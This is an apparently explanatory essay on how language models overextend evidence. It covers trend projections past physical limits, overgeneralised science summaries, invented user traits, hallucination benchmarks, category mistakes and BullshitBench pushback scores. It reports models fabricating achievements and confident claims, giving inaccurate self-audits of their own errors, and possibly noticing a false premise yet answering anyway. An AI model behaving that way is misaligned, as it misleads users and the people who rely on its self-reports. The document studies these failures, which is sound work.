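Assume a chip that uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, erases one bit each time, and belongs to a line of chips whose energy use halves every two years. After *t* years the trend gives

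*E*(*t*) = 10⁻¹⁵ × 2^(−*t*/2) joules.

The starting energy is about 348,000 times the bound, or roughly 2^18.4 times, so the line meets the bound after about 18.4 halvings, or 37 years.

| Years from start | Halvings | Energy on the trend line (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 348,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 340 |
| 30 | 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 11 |
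| 36 | 18 | 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.3 |
| 38 | 19 | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 3.0 × 10⁻²³ | 0.01 |

The equation doesn't change at year 37. On a logarithmic chart, the trend is a straight line that continues downward indefinitely, and the formula gives a value for year 50 just as it does for year 5.

More data from the early years would not help much either. A second curve could fall at the same rate but level off at the bound instead of passing through it. At year 20 the two curves differ by 0.3%, less than ordinary measurement error, so an analyst with two decades of data could fit either one. At year 30 they differ by 9%, and at year 40 the second curve is four times as high as the first. The usual measures of fit describe how closely a curve follows the points already collected. A prediction interval widens with distance, but it is normally calculated on the assumption that the curve has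 the right shape. Detecting the error therefore requires knowledge of the physical bound, and an automatic check can catch it only if someone has specified which bound applies.

An assistant that reads 3 × 10⁻²³ joules off the line for year 50 is wrong about the original machine. The figure can hold only if the assistant drops an assumption. Cooling the chip to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, lowers the bound to about a quarter of its value and postpones the crossing by four years, not counting the energy used for cooling. Reversible computing would make a bigger difference. Each step keeps enough information for the machine to run it backwards, so the machine need not erase bits as it computes, and Landauer's bound does not limit its operations in the same way. The assumptions may also be too generous. If each operation erases 64 bits, the line meets the limit after about 25 years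 instead of 37.

A sound answer would therefore give the date when the trend crosses the bound and name what would have to change for it to continue. Mentioning reversible computing doesn't justify the original figure, because the halvings came from chips that erase bits and are no evidence of how fast a different kind of machine would improve. A projection that stays above the bound can still fail, since cost or engineering can end a trend long before physics does.

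### Findings stretched to a wider population

A clinical trial covers particular patients, doses and periods, and a summary can omit any of them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measures how often this happens in 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature*, and some also summarised 100 full articles on clinical studies.

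They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things: made a claim about a whole category without a quantity (a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense where the authors had reported their sample's results in the past tense, or recommended an action where the authors had only described a result. A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not. Because the test compares the summary with its source, it shows that a claim became broader, but not that it is false.

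Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one when the models were simply asked to summarise.

| Model family | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34; GPT-4 Turbo: 50 | ChatGPT-4o: 65; ChatGPT-4.5: 41 |
| LLaMA | LLaMA 2 70B: 51 | LLaMA 3.3 70B: 89 |
| Claude | Claude 2: 19 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40 |
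| DeepSeek | not tested | DeepSeek: 46 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to do worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. The two LLaMA models are the best evidence, because they ran both through the same kind of interface at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. They reached most of the other newer models through chat websites that hide this setting. Temperature matters because lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the trend may not have lasted.

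They also recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The counts in the table support this less well than the significance tests do. Claude's count of generalised summaries doubled from the oldest version to the newest, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose increase they call significant. The *p*-value for that increase is 0.047, which is above the stricter threshold of 0.025 they set for this analysis.

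They also describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio. Such conclusions appeared in 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts, so they were about four and a half times as common in the summaries.

Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87. LLaMA 3.3's reached 93, so it broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts that had restricted conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but add that nobody has tested this explanation for models. They also suspect that training on human ratings rewards confident, widely applicable answers.

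People overstate research too, so the models' summaries should be compared with human ones. For the 100 clinical articles, the researchers used summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where physicians and other experts summarise new studies for colleagues. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude or LLaMA models. The experts are a demanding standard, and a university press office trying to attract attention might have done worse.

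How much harm these percentages represent depends on how the summaries broadened the claims. In the detailed counts for the older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that changed the past tense to the present in every condition, so a change of tense was evidently enough to count as overgeneralising. For example, one abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with fewer. Few doctors would treat a patient differently because of that change.

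Other changes are more serious. In one trial, dulaglutide at 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose and the duration, and the abstract's summary of the result did not conclude that the drug was safe. Many of the broadened summaries also contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", but these did not limit the claims to the population studied.

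When a summary attributes the broader claim to the study itself, the error is fabricated authority rather than extrapolation, as in the earlier example of the drug tested only in adults. The two errors are hard to distinguish here because readers assume every sentence of a summary comes from the source, whether or not the model names it. Peters and Chin-Yee did not separate them, so their rates cover both.

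### Traits inferred from a few remarks

Assistants with memory store what users tell them and use it in later conversations. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested how far 12 models go beyond such facts. Their benchmark, MirageBench, consists of 150 fictitious users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three remarks from each user. One user, for example, works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee.

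For each user, the models carried out six tasks, such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, then split the answers into 143,616 claims about the users and sorted these into four classes. A grounded claim restates a remark, and a reasonable one adds a single common-sense step. A stereotype gives the user a trait that people associate with a group, such as software engineers. A fabricated claim has no basis in the remarks. Sun and colleagues call the last two classes over-inference. A human annotator sorted 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

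The rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B and averaged 41.6%. It varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Over-inference | Of which stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% | 19.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 7.8% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% | 9.1% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% | 10.2% |
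| Write a dating profile | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% | 8.8% |

The remark about climbing can justify suggesting a gift for a climber, but none of the three remarks describes the engineer's home. When asked about the home, the models generated a description with "a modern, functional design", warm lighting and a few plants.

These rates are an upper limit on hallucination as defined here, which requires the model to present the claim as fact. The prompt about the home asks what the assistant *thinks* it looks like, so any answer is openly a guess. One example of a stereotype contains the word "probably". The models also had a standing instruction to be specific and personal. The judge also counted claims implied by the task itself, so an itinerary could be marked down for mentioning that the user was planning a weekend trip.

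Invented details are harder to excuse in the letter of recommendation, because an employer will take them as facts. The user mentioned only a job, a hobby and a cat, but the model wrote that the engineer "mentored junior colleagues". Sun and colleagues point out that the genre calls for specific achievements, so a model without any must either invent some or write a weak letter. An assistant could avoid both by asking the user for real ones.

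Not all over-inference is extrapolation, either. An invented achievement has no evidence to extend. Stereotypes fit the definition better, and they made up 10.5% of claims on average, compared with 31.1% for fabrications. A stereotype applies a belief about a population to one person, the reverse of an overbroad summary, which extends a result from a sample to a whole population. Stereotypes made up 7.6% of claims for users whose remarks went against expectations, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds, compared with 12.7% for conventional users.

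Distinguishing unsupported extrapolation from reasonable inference takes judgement. Sun and colleagues accept the claim that a user "might be a night owl" as a reasonable inference from a remark about watching anime until four in the morning. But the remark is about a single night and ends in "oops", which suggests that the user hadn't planned to stay up so late.

The models did much better when the question was about the evidence itself. When asked to list what they could infer from the three remarks and mark each item as stated or inferred, they made errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. They could evidently keep to the evidence when the task required it. This result counts against the stronger claim by Rosenbacke and colleagues, although it concerns behaviour and doesn't show what a model represents internally.

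When models were asked to audit their own answers afterwards, the answers each model marked as worse did tend to be worse. A measure of this, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. But the audits were unreliable for comparing models. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, yet it had the highest rate according to the judge. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, while the judge found 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.60, but with so few models the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. It is safer to conclude only that a low self-reported rate is no reason to prefer one model to another.

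Extrapolations about a user can also outlast the conversation. In a small pilot with two fictitious users, models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of new remarks. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, partly because the models were instructed to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. But Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because it was contradicted. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The model may later treat such an entry as something the user said and extrapolate from it.

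### What different benchmarks call overgeneralisation

Two recent benchmarks for hallucination detectors give overgeneralisation its own class. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) defines it as a claim that stays loosely connected to its source but changes the strength, scope, certainty or character of what the source supports. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a claim that starts from accurate information but is too broad for the context to support. *HalluPeer* also has separate classes for exaggeration, faulty reasoning and errors of tense or modality (such as "might" for "will"). The same changes of wording therefore get different labels under the two definitions.

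| Change from source to answer | Peters and Chin-Yee | Huang and Lane | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most patients improved" becomes "patients improve" | Overgeneralisation | Overgeneralisation | Overgeneralisation |
| "Was associated" becomes "is associated" | Overgeneralisation | Possibly an acceptable paraphrase | Temporal error |
| "May help" becomes "will help" | Not counted by itself | Overgeneralisation | Temporal error |
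| A result becomes a recommendation | Overgeneralisation | Unsupported detail | Probably a reasoning error |

The rates from these studies are therefore not interchangeable. Only the first change, where a quantity disappears, counts as an overgeneralisation in all three.

Neither benchmark reports how often models overgeneralise in ordinary use. Huang and Lane merged six existing collections of machine-written texts, 6,461 in all, in which people had marked the unsupported words. They then asked GPT-5-mini to find the 10,066 marked passages, and it found at least part of 7,542. GPT-5.4 sorted the other 2,524 and classed 14% of them as overgeneralisations. That figure covers only the passages GPT-5-mini missed, and human experts did not check the labels.

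The misses suggest that overgeneralisations are hard to detect. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes by the human annotators, and overgeneralisations make up roughly 40% of the remaining, real failures, more than any other class. An overgeneralisation may differ from the source only by a missing "some", so a detector that looks for added words, such as those in an invented detail, will miss it.

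Lin and colleagues built their examples by having the model Qwen3-32B insert chosen errors into sentences from human peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Overgeneralisation is one of nine error types, and its frequency in the data reflects their design. Without training on these examples, the models they tested recognised altered numbers and names more easily than exaggerations or errors of tense, which fits the pattern in SHAM-Bench.

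Lin and colleagues also looked for errors that nobody had planted, in 1,161 real reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference whose writers they take to be human. Annotators found 20 hallucinations across all types. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the artificial errors caught all 20, but with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. At that rate, a conference organiser would have to dismiss about a dozen false alarms for every real error. Some of the false alarms were overgeneralisations that a reviewer had quoted from the paper under review in order to criticise them.

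## Category errors: metaphors treated as measurements

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, explained what he called a category-mistake with the story of a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another institution alongside the colleges, when it is only the way they are organised. Another visitor watches cricket, learns what the bowlers, batsmen and umpires do, and asks which player supplies the team spirit. But team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, not a separate job.

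Ryle was most interested in category errors made by people who use the concepts correctly in familiar situations. John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer but can't explain why he never meets him in the street. A language model can make a similar error about a sales pipeline, the list of deals a company is working on. The model may write correctly about both viscosity and sales, and go wrong only when it combines them.

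Joining terms in one sentence can also expose the error. A shopper may buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, Ryle remarks, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. *A Many valued Semantics for Category Mistakes* (1975) quotes a similar observation by Fred Sommers: a chair can be hard and so can a question, but it is a category mistake to say that the chair and the questions were hard. Logicians dispute what such sentences prove about the meaning of "hard", but a reader can still use them as a practical test by pairing the suspect thing with something that plainly has the property. For example, "The engine oil and the sales pipeline both have a viscosity of 0.05 pascal-seconds" immediately sounds wrong.

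### Four accounts and the replies they call for

Philosophers agree that sentences containing category errors are defective but disagree about what is wrong with them. *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the competing accounts. Four of them suggest different replies to a user who asks for the viscosity of a sales pipeline.

| Account | "The pipeline's viscosity is 0.05 pascal-seconds" is | A reply that fits |
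|---|---|---|
| Meaninglessness | Grammatical, but without meaning | "That question doesn't make sense. What do you want to know about your sales?" |
| Falsity | Obviously false | "No, it isn't, and no other value would be true either." |
| No truth value | Meaningful, but neither true nor false | "No value would be right or wrong." |
| Failed presupposition | Dependent on an assumption that doesn't hold | "A sales pipeline has no viscosity, so there is no value to give." |

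The most popular account of category mistakes, which Ryle held, has been that they are meaningless. But "The thing I am thinking about is green" is a good sentence if the thing is a pen, and odd if it is the number two. A sentence can't lose its meaning because the speaker starts thinking about something else. People can also report a category mistake without making one, as in "John said that the number two is green". Metaphor is another problem for this account if, as the philosopher Paul Grice held, listeners recognise a metaphor because its literal content is blatantly false or irrelevant. "The poem is pregnant" must then have literal content.

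Treating "The number two is green" as false avoids these problems, but it makes "The number two isn't green" true, and that sounds just as odd. This oddness also makes a bare denial a poor reply, because a manager who is told only that the viscosity isn't 0.05 will ask what it is.

Timothy Williamson has an argument against the view that the sentence is neither true nor false. Ordinarily, the claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*, and false if and only if not *p*. Suppose it is neither. Since it isn't true, not *p*. Since it isn't false, not not *p*. These conclusions contradict each other. A defender can reject the ordinary principles about truth, which paradoxes such as "This sentence is false" already call into question, but the need to explain an odd sentence is a weak reason to do so.

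On the presupposition account, calling something green assumes that it has a colour, much as saying "George stopped smoking" assumes that George used to smoke. This explains why the negation is also odd, since "George didn't stop smoking" normally carries the same assumption. It also explains why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" isn't odd, since the speaker treats the assumption as open to question. This account is the most useful of the four for an assistant because it identifies the assumption that the reply should deny, which makes the reply pushback in the sense defined earlier.

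Magidor argues that the assumption is usually specific. "Green" requires its subject to have a colour, not to be a physical object, because a philosopher can say without absurdity that afterimages have colours too and that this one is green. By the same reasoning, "a pipeline isn't a liquid" is a weak explanation, because air isn't a liquid either and it has a viscosity.

The account doesn't explain what distinguishes category mistakes from other failed assumptions. A question about an invented certificate also rests on something untrue and deserves much the same reply. The other accounts don't supply an uncontroversial definition either. The definition used here, a property that things of its kind cannot have, depends on how one chooses the kind. The number two cannot be odd, but "two is odd" is an ordinary falsehood, not a category mistake, because numbers in general can be odd. The definition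 works for clear cases, and the conditions of measurement give a firmer test for quantities.

### What a measurement needs

Philosophers have reached little consensus on what measurement is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. *Measurement Across the Sciences* attempts a set of basic conditions that both physicists and experimental psychologists could accept. For judging an assistant's answer, four modest requirements are enough:

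- The thing has an attribute that varies. Rods differ in length, for example, and anyone can put them in order.
- There is a procedure for finding the value, which other people can repeat.
- The result has a unit, or at least a scale that fixes what the number means.
- The result could have come out otherwise. The needle of an ammeter would have stopped elsewhere if the current had been different.

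JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* is the definition in the official vocabulary of measurement science, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. It presupposes a description of the quantity, a procedure and a calibrated measuring system. It excludes nominal properties, such as blood group, which sort things into classes without ordering them.

The type of scale also limits what one can conclude from a number. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. It ranks minerals, but the steps between its numbers need not be equal. Celsius is an interval scale, with equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. Kelvin is a ratio scale, so an object at 600 K is twice as hot as one at 300 K.

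Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numbers by any consistent, non-random rule. The physicist Norman Campbell had a stricter standard, and objected to measuring the intensity of sensations because nobody can add one sensation to another the way one lays rods end to end. Most business metrics other than counts, times and sums of money would have trouble meeting Campbell's standard. Stevens's standard would admit a "pipeline viscosity" as long as the company calculated it by a consistent rule, but not a figure that a model made up for one answer.

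### The viscosity of a sales pipeline

BullshitBench, a collection of nonsensical questions for testing language models, includes one about the viscosity of a sales pipeline and its transition to turbulence. The question borrows from a real calculation. The Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent, is

*Re* = *ρvL* / *μ*,

where *ρ* is the fluid's density, *v* its speed, *L* a characteristic length and *μ* its viscosity. For a round pipe, *L* is the inner diameter, and flow typically turns turbulent above roughly 2,300. The table applies the formula to water and to a sales pipeline with inputs invented for this example.

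| Quantity | Water in a pipe | Sales pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre | 40 deals per stage |
| Speed | 0.12 metres per second | 0.5 stages per week |
| Length | 0.02 metres | 6 stages |
| Viscosity | 0.001 pascal-seconds | 0.05 pascal-seconds |
| Result | 2,400 | 2,400 |

Although the arithmetic is correct in both columns, an assistant could report that the pipeline has just become turbulent and advise the company to take on fewer deals.

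The Reynolds number for water has no units, because density times speed times length has the same unit as viscosity, the pascal-second (a kilogram per metre per second). It therefore stays at 2,400 if an engineer switches to inches and minutes. The units of the sales figures don't cancel, leaving deals, stages and weeks divided by pascal-seconds, so the result depends on the units chosen. Recording the speed in stages per day instead of per week changes 2,400 to about 343, which makes the "turbulent" pipeline calm even though the deals are moving at the same speed.

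A model could hide this by inventing a unit of viscosity that cancels the others. The result would then stay the same when weeks were converted to days, but it would still depend on an invented figure. A technician can find the viscosity of oil by timing a steel ball as it sinks, without knowing the Reynolds number of any pipe. There is no similar way to get 0.05 from a list of deals. With 0.04 the result is 3,000, and with 0.06 it is 2,000, which is on the other side of the threshold. *Philosophical problems concerning the meaning of measurement in physics* (1958) observes that scientists continually ask which of two conflicting measurements is correct. Two analysts who got 2,000 and 3,000 here would have no measurement to check.

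The sales version of the formula also uses the wrong kind of length. For a pipe, the length is the pipe's width, but six stages is the distance a deal travels, and a sales process has no obvious width. The threshold of 2,300 comes from experiments on fluids in round pipes, not from the formula, and flow along a flat plate has a very different threshold. Even a perfectly defined Reynolds number for sales would need a threshold from sales data.

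The genuine inputs are enough to answer a sensible version of the question. There are 240 deals in the pipeline, and each takes 12 weeks to pass through six stages at half a stage a week. If the number of deals is steady, about 20 must enter and 20 leave every week. A good reply would explain that a sales pipeline has no viscosity, give these figures and suggest looking for the stage where deals wait longest.

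### When science turns a metaphor into a quantity

A sceptic could object that this standard would have stopped good science. Aristotle classed hotness as a quality, which admits of degrees but not of equality, yet physicists now measure temperature in kelvins. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon applied the word "entropy", from the physics of heat, to messages. An assistant applying this standard at the time might have told him that messages don't have entropy.

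Shannon defined the entropy of a source of messages as

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th possible message. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. The definition uses only probabilities, so it needs no heat, and Shannon proved a consequence that anyone can test: no lossless code can use fewer bits per message, on average, than the entropy of the source. The resemblance to physics was also more than verbal. The standard formula for entropy in statistical mechanics has the same form, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant and with a natural logarithm.

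A sales pipeline does have an entropy in Shannon's sense, which measures the uncertainty about which stage a randomly chosen deal is in. If the 240 deals are spread evenly over six stages, the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If half of them are in the first stage and the rest thin out towards the last, it falls to about 2.1 bits. A manager may have no use for the figure, but it meets all four requirements, so an assistant would be wrong to reject every question that contains a word borrowed from physics.

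A metaphor can name a measurement if the speaker openly defines the quantity rather than pretending to have found it. A company can call the median number of days a deal spends in a stage its "pipeline viscosity", or call a questionnaire score its "trust temperature". The median might be 14 days this quarter and 20 the next. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so he would have treated even length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse as, strictly speaking, two concepts. One can reject this view and still see that viscosity measured in days is a different quantity from the viscosity of oil.

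The definition gives the company only a number of days, not a viscosity in pascal-seconds or a turbulence threshold of 2,300. If somebody compared hundreds of firms and found that completion times became erratic above a certain load, "turbulence" would be a fair name for the finding, but the evidence would come from the firms. In a pretended discovery, nobody has done that work. The conclusions come from physics along with the borrowed word, and there is usually no rule for repeating the measurement.

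### The case of technical debt

The line between metaphor and measurement is harder to draw for technical debt. Programmers use the phrase for software shortcuts that save time now but require extra work later, much as a loan requires interest payments. The phrase began as a metaphor, but companies now assign figures to the debt.

A quantity, such as a debt, need not be a substance. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle's book, describes a hypothetical man who wonders what containers a bank uses to hold "anti-cash" until the regular cash arrives. A bank balance is a real quantity, but he is wrong to ask how it is stored. It is a similar mistake to object that code contains no debt because nobody can find any in the files.

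Reporting technical debt in hours or euros isn't necessarily a category error. Suppose a program scans a company's code, finds 300 known flaws, allows 20 minutes to repair each, and reports 100 hours of technical debt, or €8,000 at €80 an hour. The figure follows an explicit rule and varies between projects, and a developer could test it by timing some repairs and might find that they take twice as long. It is still a crude index, because it misses bad design decisions that scanners don't list.

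The loan comparison is less reliable for interest, which depends on the company's plans as well as on the code. A shortcut creates extra work only when somebody has to change the code around it, so the same flaw may cost thousands of euros in one product and nothing in another that the company is about to retire. A team could still estimate the interest by recording how many extra hours of work its shortcuts cause each month.

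If an assistant that has seen no code tells a manager, "Your technical debt is €2.4 million," it has invented the figure, and evidence could replace it with a better one. The sentence isn't a category error despite the metaphor, because code can have a repair cost. Advising the manager to refinance the debt at a lower rate would be a category error, because there is no lender. A checker therefore has to look at how the phrase is used in the answer.

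### How models handle metaphors and odd sentences

Experiments on figurative language give some idea of how models might make these errors, although none of the three described here asked a model for a measurement. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) used five collections of sentence pairs to test whether seven models could tell if one sentence followed from another that contained a metaphor, such as "devour" for reading a book. The researchers then had a different model rewrite the metaphors literally and repeated the test.

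When the prompt led the models through the task in steps, all seven averaged higher accuracy on the metaphors than on the literal paraphrases. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 92.1% on the metaphors and 85.9% on the paraphrases. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that performance depends more on surface features, such as sentence length and the words two sentences share, than on metaphor. The paraphrasing may explain part of the gap. The researchers kept the original answers, so any paraphrase that changed the meaning would have counted against the models.

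On one collection, Fig-QA, the four smallest models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 1.5 to 7.3 percentage points higher on the literal versions. Its paired sentences begin identically and end in contrasting metaphors, so shared words probably provide fewer clues to the answer. This supports the worry about surface features. "Pipeline", "flow" and "viscosity" often appear together in engineering texts, and a model that relied on such associations might respond to a question about sales as if it were about oil. The study doesn't test this, because judging whether a sentence follows from a metaphor is a different task from noticing that a quantity doesn't exist.

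Another possible cause is that models are good at finding ways to make sense of odd sentences. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) reports an experiment in which two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote short contexts for 200 sentences from collections of implausible or anomalous text. Crowd workers rated how much sense each sentence made, from 1 to 7, first alone and then in context. The average rating rose from about 3.9 to 5.3 with Phi's contexts and to 5.4 with Llama's. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 after Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run. Neither model wrote a context that made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin."

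The raters agreed only weakly, and seeing each sentence alone first may have encouraged them to raise the second score. Still, the gain is large, and Olsen and Padó found that many of the supposedly nonsensical sentences made fair sense to people even without help. They propose using context to separate sentences that are merely unusual from pure nonsense. This test is too lenient for claims about measurement. A story about a sluggish sales team makes "our pipeline is viscous" a reasonable remark, but it doesn't supply a value in pascal-seconds. A model's ability to make sense of such sentences can even make matters worse if it adopts a figurative reading without telling the user and then answers with a literal number.

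Models seem to distinguish figurative from literal uses of language. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) examined activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, in seven open models. They averaged the activations separately for metaphorical sentences, such as "The welcome is warm", and for literal ones, and took the difference as a "metaphor direction". Where the models had mislabelled sentences as literal or metaphorical, shifting the activations along this direction corrected between 54% and 88% of the errors, depending on the model.

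The same shift changed how the models explained adjectives, though less reliably. For an icy pavement, Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" as cold and slippery before the shift and as cold and unfriendly after it. Across the seven models, the method turned 26% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, but only 3% to 28% of metaphorical explanations into literal ones. For a heated washer, Llama's definition of "heated" after the shift was "having a high temperature, often due to strong emotions", which resembles a category error because it mixes the literal and metaphorical senses.

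Li and colleagues used short English sentences built on fixed templates, and they caution that metaphor may work differently in longer or more natural text. Their result also doesn't show whether a model uses this distinction when a user asks for a number. A researcher could test this by asking the same models for the viscosity of honey and of a sales pipeline, shifting their activations in both directions, and counting how often they still answer the second question in pascal-seconds.

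## Failing to notice a false premise, and noticing it but answering anyway

A model that answers "0.05 pascal-seconds" when asked for the viscosity of a sales pipeline may have failed to notice that the question makes no sense, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. The user gets the same bad number in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better information, or an instruction to check the question first, could help a model that doesn't notice the fault. A model that does notice it needs instructions or training to point it out in the answer.

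"Noticing" here means that something in a model's answer, intermediate text or activations distinguishes a false premise from a true one. It doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything. There are four kinds of evidence for noticing, but none is conclusive.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model rejects the premise when asked about it directly | The model has the knowledge | Whether it applied the knowledge to the original question |
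| The answer or the intermediate text questions the premise | The model noticed | How often models notice without writing it down |
| Activations differ between false and true premises | The model carries information about the falsehood | Whether this information affects the answer |
| Altering the activations produces a correction | The model can use the information | Whether it was using the information before |

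The easiest test is to ask the model directly whether the premise is true, but the result is also the easiest to overinterpret. A model could know the right fact and not apply it when answering the original question, like people who know that Noah built the ark but still try to answer how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

### What BullshitBench measures

Peter Gostev of Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, built BullshitBench to test whether models challenge nonsensical questions. Version 2 has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They combine real technical terms, using 13 techniques to make nonsense look legitimate.

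Some of the questions contain category errors. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a blog post about the benchmark, mentions one on the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, which treats a legal duty as something that can be measured in each paragraph. Another concerns "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases. No such procedure exists, so the term resembles an invented standard. The question also contains a category error, because the pylorus is part of the stomach, not of a database.

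Other questions are less clearly nonsense. One from the conference talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) asks how much of the variation in a team's software release frequency to attribute to the code's indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. Claude Sonnet replied that nobody can meaningfully measure this. Gemini replied that the question doesn't strictly make sense, but that both features are good proxies for a team's engineering culture and programming language.

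Gostev considers Gemini's second point wrong. But a statistician could record all three quantities and run the calculation, and programming languages do differ in their indentation conventions. The question assumes an effect without evidence, so it is closer to an unsupported extrapolation than to a category error. On questions like this, a model can lose marks for a partly defensible answer.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each answer. An answer is green if it identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage with it, amber if it raises some problems but still works within the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. Arena tested 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and ranked them by their share of green answers.

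| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

These percentages pool all 13 techniques, so they aren't rates for category errors alone. Arena's account is also inconsistent, since it puts Claude models in the first 11 places, the lowest at 74%, although Qwen 3.5 scored 78%. The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and several of their developers have since released others.

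Models have only recently begun to score well at rejecting nonsense prompts. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time.

The effect of model size is unclear. Arena reports that larger models tend to do better, but Gostev saw no clear pattern among open models and called the result inconclusive. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, far more than Qwen 3.5, but scored 65 points lower. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, since both models can presumably explain what a fiduciary duty is. DeepSeek V3.2 may not have applied what it had learned, or it may have noticed the false premises and not mentioned them, but the scores alone can't show which.

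### More reasoning, but not more pushback

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Arena found that more reasoning lowered the pushback rate in several model families, and concluded that this was true of most families outside Anthropic. If bad answers came from too little reasoning, more of it should have helped.

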